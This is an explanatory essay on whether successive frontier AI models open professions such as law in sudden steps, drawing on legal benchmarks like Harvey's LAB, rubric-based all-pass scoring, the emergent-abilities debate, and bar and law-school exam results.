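# Whether new AI models open professions in steps, and what legal work shows

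## The claim that each model generation opens a new profession

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading frontier models and replace them every few months. Each replacement begins a new model generation, as when OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Some investors, founders and researchers believe that these releases change professional work in steps. They think AI can't do a given kind of work adequately until a particular release makes it workable, and that a later release does the same for another profession. They often cite law and programming as examples.

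Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, made a general version of the argument in 2024. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, he said a new technology "isn't good enough compared to an older alternative, until suddenly it is." He compared AI to the digital camera, which remained a niche product for years while its resolution improved. Once the resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, he wrote, digital cameras dominated the market within a couple of years.

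His own example involved small chores, like transcribing the data in an old PDF. GPT-4 had stumbled when he tried it on them earlier that year. When he gave such a job to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both did it almost flawlessly. He decided to hand over tasks of that sort from then on, though he still meant to check the results, because using the model now took much less effort than doing the work himself and probably produced fewer mistakes than a research assistant would make.

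The entrepreneur Nicolas Bustamante applied the same idea to startups in a January 2026 essay, *Model-Market Fit*. The title plays on "product-market fit", investors' term for having a product that customers actively want. Bustamante argues that customers can't want a product whose underlying model is unable to do the job. He says GPT-4 (2023) opened law and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) opened coding, and that both markets then grew quickly. He considered other fields, including drug discovery, still closed. A piece in the investor newsletter The VC Corner, also titled *Model-Market Fit*, builds on his essay and tells founders that an apparent lack of demand often means the model isn't capable enough yet.

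Bustamante proposes a test with three conditions. The model must get the same inputs as a human expert, produce output that a customer would pay for, and do so without significant human correction. In law, the condition on inputs rules out demonstrations in which somebody has already found the relevant clause and pasted it into the prompt. The condition on correction matters most, and "significant" is vague enough that two lawyers could disagree about whether the same draft meets it. Because the test has only two possible results, yes and no, the answer will change on a particular day even if the model's skill rises at an even rate.

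### What lawyers do, and why one omission matters

Lawyers advise and represent clients. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, their duties include researching and interpreting the law, presenting facts, and preparing and filing documents. Research means finding the statutes and court decisions relevant to a client's question. Drafting covers contracts, court filings and letters. Review means checking other people's documents for problems, often in a data room, the collection of contracts and records that a company opens to a prospective buyer's lawyers. Advocacy means arguing for a client in court or in a negotiation, and advice means telling the client what to do.

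AI affects some kinds of legal work more than others. In *The training crisis*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue that AI is automating document review, legal research, first drafts and due diligence (the investigation a buyer makes before a deal). Firms have traditionally given that work to junior lawyers. People who say that a model opened law mostly mean this work.

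The steps of a legal assignment depend on one another. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, gives the example of a lawyer who reads an unfamiliar complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), identifies its claims, researches the governing law, assesses possible defenses and writes a memo for the client. An answer can reach a defensible conclusion but leave out a material issue, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point. It can also contain a material hallucination, which is an invented or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These can be hard to notice in a fluent memo.

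Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, has published an example of how much one missed contract clause can matter. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. A partner gives a short instruction to review the data room, which holds eight material contracts and other papers that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The reviewer must find every change-of-control provision, meaning any clause that gives the other party new rights if the company is sold, and write a memo for the deal team and the board that rates each risk and recommends what to do. One license changes from exclusive to non-exclusive after a sale, so a buyer who doesn't know about that clause may pay for exclusive rights that end when the deal closes.

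Grupen and colleagues write that a memo that finds eight of ten such risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing issue could change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo the analysis, or come to light after closing. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), a legal journalist's account of the benchmark, says more bluntly that one missed issue could blow up the transaction.

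That standard suits a memo going to a board, but it is harsh on a first draft going to a senior colleague, who may be happy to get eight risks in minutes and look for the others herself. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the models are arguably very useful already under experienced supervision, and that the open question is when a lawyer will need to give their work only "a quick once-over". So the claim that AI can do legal work has at least two meanings, which may become true years apart.

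### How testers score such work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Until recently, legal benchmarks mostly consisted of short problems, such as answering a question about a contract or comparing two cases. Harvey's newer benchmark, LAB, contains more than 1,200 complete assignments like the Crestview memo.

Testers grade an assignment with a rubric, a list of requirements, called rubric criteria, that the finished work either meets or fails. The Crestview rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, how severe the problem is, how much money it puts at risk, and what to do about it. The criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria that a model meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion.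 A model that met 55 of the 57 Crestview criteria would score 96% on that task by the criterion pass rate and 0% by the all-pass rate.

Testers differ over which score to emphasize. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, describes its own version of the benchmark, with 120 private tasks, in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Its main measure is the all-pass rate, which it says matches the standard for professional legal work. Vals AI, another independent tester, reports the criterion pass rate alongside the all-pass rate. Thomson Reuters objects to relying on yes-or-no criteria alone, as both rates do, because such scores can hide a subtle misapplication of the law.

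The Crestview task requires an agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, rather than a chatbot answering one question. The harness is the software, tools and instructions that let the model work this way. In Vals AI's tests, the harness supplies six tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and running commands, plus packaged skills for Word documents, slides and spreadsheets. A score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Scores also vary from run to run, so Anthropic's engineers advise making several attempts, or trials, at each task.

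### Three things a "step" could be

People who say that a release opened a profession may be making any of three claims, and each would leave different traces.

The claim may mean that a model's underlying skill rose much faster between two releases than the earlier trend implied. If law opened to AI this way, even measures that give partial credit should show the jump. Criterion pass rates and scores on short legal questions should rise sharply, and lawyers who compare the old and new models without knowing which is which should notice an unusually large gap.

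The claim may mean that the share of work good enough to use jumps when models pass a professional standard, even though their skill improves at its ordinary pace. If so, the pass rate on individual criteria should rise fairly smoothly, while the share of tasks that pass every criterion should rise abruptly. The jump should also come earlier for a firm that accepts rough first drafts than for one that wants memos it can send out after a light check.

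People who make this claim may also mean a jump in adoption, a sudden rise in use or spending after a release, whether or not the model's skill jumped too. Mollick's 2024 post gives an example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with "artifacts", small programs that it writes and runs in front of the user. OpenAI had offered a more full-featured tool for over a year, but artifacts were quicker and easier to use, which was enough to cross what Mollick calls "a threshold of use". Skill can also improve before adoption does. His December 2025 post on One Useful Thing, *The Shape of AI*, notes that however fast AI finds promising drugs, clinical trials still need patients and regulators still need time.

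Most of Mollick and Bustamante's argument depends only on the claims about usable work and adoption. Mollick expects models to cross thresholds "as models steadily improve", and the camera comparison depends on resolution having risen gradually. Bustamante's conditions concern what a customer will pay for and how much correction the output needs. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, made the usable-work claim in January 2026. He wrote that the models of the previous November had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which opened up much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026).

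*The Shape of AI* also explains why different kinds of work might open at different times. A job consists of many tasks, and AI may do most of them well while one weak skill holds up the rest. Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. When a developer fixes it, all the work it was holding up becomes possible at once. Mollick says that for over a year models had been able to condense a book into the content of a good slide presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. Good presentations followed once Google's image model Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a picture. On this account, a real but narrow jump in ability produces a much wider jump in usable work. Mollick counts hallucination as a reverse salient for tasks that demand complete accuracy, and much legal work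 demands it.

Some people do claim a broad jump in ability for legal work. Roberts and Wilkins report that Harvey's founders describe the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as the moment legal AI became viable, and add that the improvement in reasoning "was that significant". But their essay treats the model as only one of four factors that multiply to produce a good result, along with context about the client and the deal, skill in using AI, and legal expertise. If so, usable work could also jump because a firm organized its documents, without a new model.

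The word "generation" is also ambiguous. In 2025 it often meant a large increase in scale. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, an analysis from a research institute that tracks AI trends, defined the next generation as models trained with more than ten times the computing power used for GPT-4, and predicted a jump in performance at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Companies now release models much more often than such increases occur. If each release counts as a generation, the claim would require a new profession every few months, but Bustamante's own two cases are more than a year apart, with several releases between them.

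### The case for a smooth curve

The opposing view is that AI progress is broad and continuous, and that people decide in hindsight when a profession "opened". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for continuity in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. He writes that every few months the public decides either that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything, but behind these swings he sees "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". His evidence, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, is the scaling laws, under which systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks.

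Glenn Lockwood, annotating the essay, is not quite convinced. He notes that the scaling laws look jagged up close and smooth from a distance, and he compares Amodei's reading to the way people kept reinterpreting Moore's law so that it would survive. The objection has some force, since an average over enough skills will look smooth even if individual skills improve in bursts. Legora, a competitor of Harvey, provided an example in September 2026. By its own measurements, which Artificial Lawyer reports, GPT-6 Astra beat the previous model by nearly 40% on one task, checking every figure in a set of draft accounts against the supporting records, but by an average of only about 3% across all the tasks in Legora's benchmark. The release would be a large improvement for a lawyer who spends her weeks on those checks, but most of her colleagues would barely notice it.

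Mollick accepts much of the view that AI progress is smooth. In an interview with Sana Labs, he said that the frontier expands outward most of the time, with coding on a steady exponential path. The exception he gave was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and brought a "sudden leap" on tasks where AI had been weak. By June 2026, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, he thought the leading measures of how much real work AI can do were all rising faster than exponentially. Such a trend makes a jump in ability harder to identify, because any large gain can be read as the next point on the curve. In his headlines, Mollick called GPT-5.5 an "impressive step on the curve" in April 2026 but Claude Fable "another big jump" in June.

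People disagree widely about where the line goes, which is the best evidence that they draw it afterwards. Bustamante says coding opened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Willison and the software writer Martin Fowler both put the capability line at November 2025, and Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) partly credits Claude Code, the harness around Anthropic's model. Willison later titled a post *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Sources also disagree about the order of the professions. Bustamante says law opened before coding, while the headline of NDTV's *First Coders, Now Lawyers?*, on Anthropic's May 2026 tools for law firms, puts coding first.

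Some of this disagreement comes from people applying different standards to different work. Building a whole feature alone is a much higher bar than suggesting a programmer's next few lines, so both dates for coding could be right. The same goes for law. GPT-4 may well have been good enough in 2023 for a company to sell lawyers an assistant, but in September 2026 Artificial Lawyer concluded that agents could not yet handle a complex legal workflow dependably enough for lawyers to need only the lightest of checks.

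## How steady gains can produce a sudden rise in finished work

Professional work often has to meet many criteria, and a model that rarely fails any one of them can still fail the whole job most of the time. Suppose a task has k criteria and a model meets each one with probability p. If the criteria are independent, meaning that success on one makes success on another no more or less likely, the model meets all of them with probability p^k.

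Harvey's change-of-control memo for the Crestview purchase has 57 criteria. A model that meets 90% of criteria would write a memo with no misses about 0.2% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. At 95% it would succeed about 5% of the time, at 98% about 32%, and at 99% about 56%. The gain from 95% to 99% therefore adds about fifty complete memos per hundred attempts, while the gain from 90% to 95% adds only about five, even though it is larger and would look more impressive on most tests.

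The number of criteria matters as much as the model's skill, and that number depends on who writes the rubric. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking, consulting and legal tasks, averages 4.06 criteria per task because its experts wrote criteria only for what was essential to the work. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional spreadsheets, has about 11. The table applies the formula to rubrics of roughly these lengths and to the Crestview memo. Its last column also counts memos with one or two misses, which a reviewer might be able to fix.

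| Criteria met | 4 criteria, no misses | 11 criteria, no misses | 57 criteria, no misses | 57 criteria, at most two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 31% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 95% | 81% | 57% | 5% | 45% |
| 98% | 92% | 80% | 32% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 56% | 98% |

A task with a short rubric can still be hard. In *APEX-Agents*, banking tasks have fewer criteria than legal ones because many require a single number, such as an updated earnings figure. The agent has to get many intermediate values right to reach that number, so one criterion can cover dozens of steps. Two benchmarks of the same profession could therefore date a model's "breakthrough" a year apart if they divide the work into criteria differently.

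The formula also shows how sudden the rise would be. If each model generation halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the share of complete Crestview memos goes from 0.2% to 5%, 24% and 49%. One more halving takes it to 70%. For small error rates, p^k is close to e^(−m), where m is the average number of criteria missed per memo, and under steady halving the share rises fastest when m is about 1. When m is much higher, nearly every memo misses several criteria, so halving the misses seldom produces a complete memo, and when m is much lower, most memos are already complete.

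Even at the steepest point, one halving adds only about 25 percentage points. That is a fast rise over three or four generations, which falls short of the claim that a single release opened law. A single date would require another threshold, such as a firm starting to delegate memos once half of them come back without errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a measure reporting only whether a continuous score exceeds a cutoff can change sharply while the underlying scores shift smoothly.

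### Checking the formula against real scores

Real models finish more work than the formula predicts. On *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Vals AI's version of Harvey's benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria in November 2026. If it met each of 57 criteria independently at that rate, it would pass about 12% of tasks, but it passed 27.1%. The Crestview memo, with its 57 criteria, is a fair stand-in for the other tasks, since Harvey's public set has over 75,000 criteria across 1,250 tasks, or about 60 each.

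If a model met each criterion independently with probability 0.963, it would meet every criterion in the observed 27.1% of tasks if each task had about 35 criteria, since ln(0.271) / ln(0.963) ≈ 35. The same calculation gives between 30 and 37 criteria for the other seven models whose two scores Vals AI sets side by side. It gives between 27 and 30 for the four best models in the July 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, which used a different harness and grader.

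The main reason is probably that a model's errors cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose a model meets 99% of the criteria on the easier half of the tasks and 93.6% on the harder half. The average is still 96.3%. With 57 criteria per task, the model would pass 56% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, or 29% overall, which is close to Gemini 4 Argon's result.

Errors also cluster within a task. The Crestview rubric groups its criteria by legal issue, so a model that never opens the relevant contract fails a whole group of criteria at once. If six misses all come from one unread contract, they leave errors in one memo instead of as many as six.

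Some of the gap may come from differences in rubric length rather than from clustering. Short rubrics are easier to pass, so the average is higher than it would be if every rubric had 57 items. The figure of 35 therefore summarizes how the two scores relate and is not a count of anything in the rubric.

When errors cluster in the harder tasks, the rise in finished work is gentler than p^57 implies, though still fairly steep. In the same half-easy, half-hard set, halving the error rate on both kinds of task raises the share of tasks passed from 29% to 45%. With independent errors and the same average error rate, the share would nearly triple, from 12% to 34%. A model with clustered errors starts passing tasks sooner but then gains more slowly, because it already passes most of the easy tasks and still makes several errors on each hard one.

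Grading mistakes have the opposite effect, because they hold down the pass rate of nearly perfect models. AI models do the grading on these benchmarks. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) compared three candidate model graders with human engineers for *sudo L7*, a software engineering benchmark from the data company Surge AI. Each grader agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of individual criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Legal criteria may be easier to judge than software ones, but a grader that wrongly failed 1% of the criteria a memo met would still reject a flawless 57-criterion memo 44% of the time.

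Faulty criteria have a similar effect. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks that Vals AI uses. If those tasks have about 60 criteria each, the 17 were roughly a quarter of a percent of all criteria, too few to noticeably change the criterion pass rate. But up to 14% of the tasks contained at least one, and no model could have passed those tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

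Researchers were debating this effect years before anyone graded AI on deal memos. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored much higher. On a set of 57 subject tests that includes law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

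Wei and colleagues had already noted that requiring an exact match on a long answer could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six of their tasks, a finer measure of error did improve among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick an option.

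In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden gains in ability come from how answers are scored. If an answer is L tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. This formula assumes that the tokens are independent, which they admit in a footnote isn't really true. They tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, it improved steadily.

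They also tested the models on more questions, and even the small models beat chance on exact answers. The earlier tests had been too short to detect such low success rates. Legal benchmarks have the same weakness. In the July launch results from Artificial Analysis, 13 of the 28 models passed none of the 120 tasks. However, a model with a true pass rate of 0.3% would score zero about seven times in ten. A later model that passes four tasks may therefore look like the first one able to do the work.

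The usual scoring for multiple choice also has a threshold, since a model gets full credit if it ranks the right option first and nothing otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models by the probability they gave to the right option, the jumps disappeared. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two measures, multiple-choice grading and exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models by choosing a suitable cutoff. This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't prove that scoring creates every jump. They say that language models may have some abilities that really are emergent.

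Later experiments found some sudden jumps in ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured error on a continuous scale instead of requiring exact answers, so scoring thresholds can't be the whole cause.

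*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of small models during training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying this attention pattern into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. Larger models tended to learn the pattern earlier, but the timing varied with the random start.

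These are tiny models learning tiny skills, so the results carry over to legal work only loosely. They do show that an average can rise smoothly even when individual skills appear suddenly. A legal memo draws on many small skills, and if each one arrives abruptly but at a different time, the share of criteria met will still climb evenly. Because of the randomness in training, part of the difference between one model generation and the next may be luck, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times to find out how often it learns a particular skill.

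Forecasting remains hard for the same reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the error measure minimized in training, which changes very predictably with model size, with performance on particular tasks, which doesn't.

### Whether all-or-nothing grading suits legal work

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study of whether human judgment itself has a threshold. That question matters more for law than for arithmetic. If clients can't use a memo with a fault in it, then a jump in the all-pass rate matters to them, even if the model's skill improved smoothly.

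Harvey takes this view. The strongest reason for it, which Grupen and colleagues don't spell out in their eight-of-ten example, is that the partner reading the memo can't tell that anything is missing. A memo that covers eight risks well looks finished, yet one of the two it omits could be the license that loses its exclusivity.

But this argument is about missed risks, so it supports a narrower rule than the one Harvey adopted. The Crestview rubric has nine issues but 57 criteria. Some criteria test whether the memo caught the license problem. Others test whether it added up the total financial exposure, built a timeline of the consents the buyer needs, or reconciled the contracts' different definitions of a change of control. Harvey's rubrics also cover severity ratings and formatting choices. Under all-pass grading, one wrong severity rating fails a memo just as a missed license does,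 though a partner could correct the rating in a minute.

Harvey used to give models partial credit for unfinished work. In its *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), a model earned points for each requirement according to its importance and lost points for errors such as hallucinations, which a person would have to correct. The score was meant to show what percentage of a lawyer-quality work product the model had completed, which is useful to a lawyer who intends to finish the draft herself. Harvey's own system scored 74%, and the company wrote that general-purpose models had solved "the blank page problem". By 2026 the leading models met about 95% of individual criteria, so partial-credit scores could barely distinguish them, and Harvey wanted to know which tasks a firm could delegate.

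Other benchmarks make only some criteria mandatory. In *sudo L7*, the 374 most serious of the 1,287 criteria can fail an attempt, an average of about six per task. Heiner and colleagues justify this strictness by arguing that one overstated claim in a colleague's report makes a reviewer doubt the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another software benchmark, gives partial credit, but a solution must pass certain criteria, called blockers, to earn full marks. Four of its models would have scored between 1% and 4% with pass-or-fail scoring alone. With partial credit they scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead. Harvey could apply the same idea to law by making the nine issues mandatory and giving partial credit for the rest.

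How useful a near miss is depends on how long it takes to find the fault and fix it. Fixing is usually quick. If the partner knows that the memo left out a consent deadline, she can look it up and add it. Finding the fault can take a long time. To be sure that a memo has caught every change-of-control clause, she has to reread the eight material contracts, which is a large part of the job she delegated. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, a Thomson Reuters essay, Alexander (2026) adds that a real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one, which a reader can detect by looking it up.

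Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* now publishes a near-pass rate, which counts work that misses no more than one or two criteria, and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, however many criteria it meets. The hallucination rule can reverse a ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%, but Muse Spark averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task to Astra's 0.06 and passed 8.9% of tasks to Astra's 15.0%.

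If a reviewer can find and fix two misses with little effort, the last column of the table is the relevant one, and most of the rise in usable memos comes as the model improves from meeting 90% of criteria to 98%. A firm that wants to send memos out unchecked has to wait for the rise that starts around 95% and is still under way at 99%. A partner who would have read all the contracts anyway, because her name is on the advice, is an intermediate and probably common case. The draft saves her writing time at any of these levels, and she may never notice a jump. Settling the matter for a given kind of work would require comparing the time lawyers take to check and correct a near-miss memo with the time they take to write one from scratch. Neither the criterion pass rate nor the all-pass rate measures this.

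## Exams and short legal questions across model generations

The longest record of AI's legal skill comes from tests in which a model answers each question once. Researchers can cheaply rerun these tests on each new model, and most are scored question by question, so a jump in ability should show up in the scores.

### The bar exam

Most US states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which lasts two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The rest come from six essays and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo. A score of 270 is enough to pass almost everywhere that uses the exam.

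In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the exam's multiple-choice questions to successive OpenAI models. GPT-3, first released in 2020, answered 34.2% correctly, GPT-3.5 45.1%, an early version of ChatGPT 49.2%, and GPT-4 75.7%. Human test-takers averaged about 68%. On the full exam, which includes essays and practical tasks, GPT-4 scored about 297 points and passed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

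This gain was large whatever the pass mark. Katz and colleagues also had the models rank the options, which gives a finer measure than right or wrong. Averaged over the seven subjects, the right answer was among the top two choices 60% of the time for GPT-3.5, 68% for ChatGPT and 86% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. The gain varied by subject, with GPT-4 improving on ChatGPT by 40 points in contracts but only 12 in real property. The two models were released four months apart, but OpenAI was probably developing both at once.

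OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this figure holds only against the results of a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Against a July sitting, GPT-4 scores at about the 68th percentile. Using national averages and New York's pass rate to estimate how first-time candidates score, Martínez put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile among them. Among people who passed, it falls between the 45th and 48th percentile overall and at the 15th on the written half. The original researchers reject the conclusion that the performance was overstated, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

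Martínez's corrections matter a good deal for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers. They matter less for whether GPT-4 was a jump over GPT-3.5, because they also lower GPT-3.5, to the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. A rise from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd is still very large. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost the same as the original result. With different prompts, GPT-4 scored between 70.9% and 79.5%, a range about a third as wide as its lead over ChatGPT.

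The essay scores are less reliable. Members of Katz's team graded the essays themselves by comparing them with sample answers whose scores are unknown. They had neither the official rubric nor the training that bar graders get. They didn't grade blind at first, though they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers.

People who cite the bar exam as evidence that AI improves in steps are citing the largest gain OpenAI reported. Martínez notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 on the LSAT (the US law school admission test), 36 on the verbal part of the GRE (a graduate admission test), and none on the GRE's writing part.

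By March 2026, newer models were answering about 90% of official practice questions correctly. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), by Descrybe, a company that sells legal AI, reports results on 200 of these questions, apparently the same set that Katz used. ChatGPT 5.2 got 93.5% right, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe's own product got 100%.

Some of that gain may come from memorization. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for Katz's questions and found none, but Descrybe concedes that it can't rule out exposure for any system it tested, including its own. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) notes that the training portion of MMLU, a popular public collection of tests, includes older bar questions, so any developer could have trained on them.

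Even if memory played no part, progress was much slower after GPT-4. The error rate on these questions fell from 51% to 24% between ChatGPT and GPT-4, then took another 33 months to fall to 6.5%, halving about every 17 months.

### Law-school exams

Law professors have graded models on their own final exams, which mostly ask for essays. ChatGPT earned nothing higher than a B in autumn 2022, according to *From C Student to Valedictorian*, a blog post by the software company The Contract Network. A year later, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave GPT-4 Turbo grades from D to B+.

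In spring 2025 the Maryland group gave eight finals to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists three A+s, in constitutional law, property and legal profession, along with an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. The professors could explain two of the weaker grades. In administrative law, o3's training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the field's central case. In secured transactions, the professors had forgotten to give it part of the instructions. When they gave o3 a professor's full 70,000 words of class notes for one exam, it did slightly worse.

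o3's lowest grade, a B, was only one step below GPT-4 Turbo's highest. That is a big improvement in about three semesters, but the Maryland results include no models in between, so they can't show whether the improvement came all at once.

A year later the group repeated the exercise with GPT-5.5, at a higher reasoning-effort setting. It got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors concluded that it did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. They suggested that AI's results on legal tests may have plateaued, but added that the difference could be noise and that progress might resume.

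The difference between o3 and GPT-5.5 could well be noise. If an A+ counts as 4.33 and an A as 4, o3 averaged about 3.8 and GPT-5.5 at least 3.9. Without its two explained grades, o3 averages 4.0. The ranking depends on how those two of the eight exams are treated, and graders disagree a lot with one another.

In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) surveys how much graders disagree. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. The reliability of their average grade was 0.96. In a German mock exam where 15 or 16 people graded each script, the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. Grades also tend to rise with length and legal jargon, which language models produce easily.

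Grades may also be affected when graders know which answers came from the AI. The 2025 Maryland grading wasn't truly blind, and the professors proposed having the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software next time. In a 2026 study, contracts professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, then rated answers without knowing which were AI-written. Stanford (2026) reports that the AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor, and that the professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. The study is good evidence that AI performed at a high level in 2026, but it compares AI with professors, so it doesn't show when AI improved.

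### Exams in other countries

AI reached the passing standard on the multiple-choice stage of the Brazilian bar exam one model generation earlier than it did on the bar exam in the United States. *LegalScore* (2025) reports the results of a dozen AI systems on ten sittings of the Brazilian stage, which has 80 questions and a pass mark of 40. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 43.7 correct answers and would have passed nine of the ten, though its accuracy of about 55% wasn't far above its 45% on the American questions. GPT-4o averaged 66.4 and did as well on the last few sittings as on the first few, which makes it less likely that it had simply memorized old papers.

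*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on the entrance exam for Delhi's judicial service. Out of 200 marks, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 86, GPT-4.1 Mini 122 and GPT-5 Chat 163, which matched the average top scorer. The two gains are similar in size, but GPT-4.1 Mini is a small, cheap model. The best model available at the time would probably have scored higher, making the second gain smaller.

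Open questions can show much bigger gains than multiple-choice ones. On written Taiwanese exam questions, *TW-LegalBench* (2026) counted 52 fully correct answers out of 580 for GPT-4o and 166 for GPT-5. Excluding a Chinese essay paper, five models met the bar admission threshold, and GPT-5 came close to the average score of admitted candidates. So a model could qualify with fully correct answers to fewer than three in ten of these questions. AI models graded the answers.

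Allens, an Australian law firm, reruns its own set of questions on Australian law. GPT-4 had the best score in 2024. In the next round, GPT-4o, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and DeepSeek R1 all beat it, mostly because their answers were stronger on legal substance. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, clearly outperformed o1 on banking and real estate.

### LegalBench and its ceiling

LegalBench is a public collection of short legal tasks, such as deciding whether a set of facts raises a particular legal issue, recalling a rule, or interpreting a clause. Vals AI tests each new model on it. On the October 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), GPT-3.5 scores 64.4%, GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%, o3 83.8% and GPT-5 86.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 87.0%, which was about the top score in January 2026. The best model in October 2026, Claude Fable 5, scores 88.6%.

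GPT-4 Turbo scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5, twice the total gain since then. New models sometimes score lower than the ones they replace. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 82.8%, three points below GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6.

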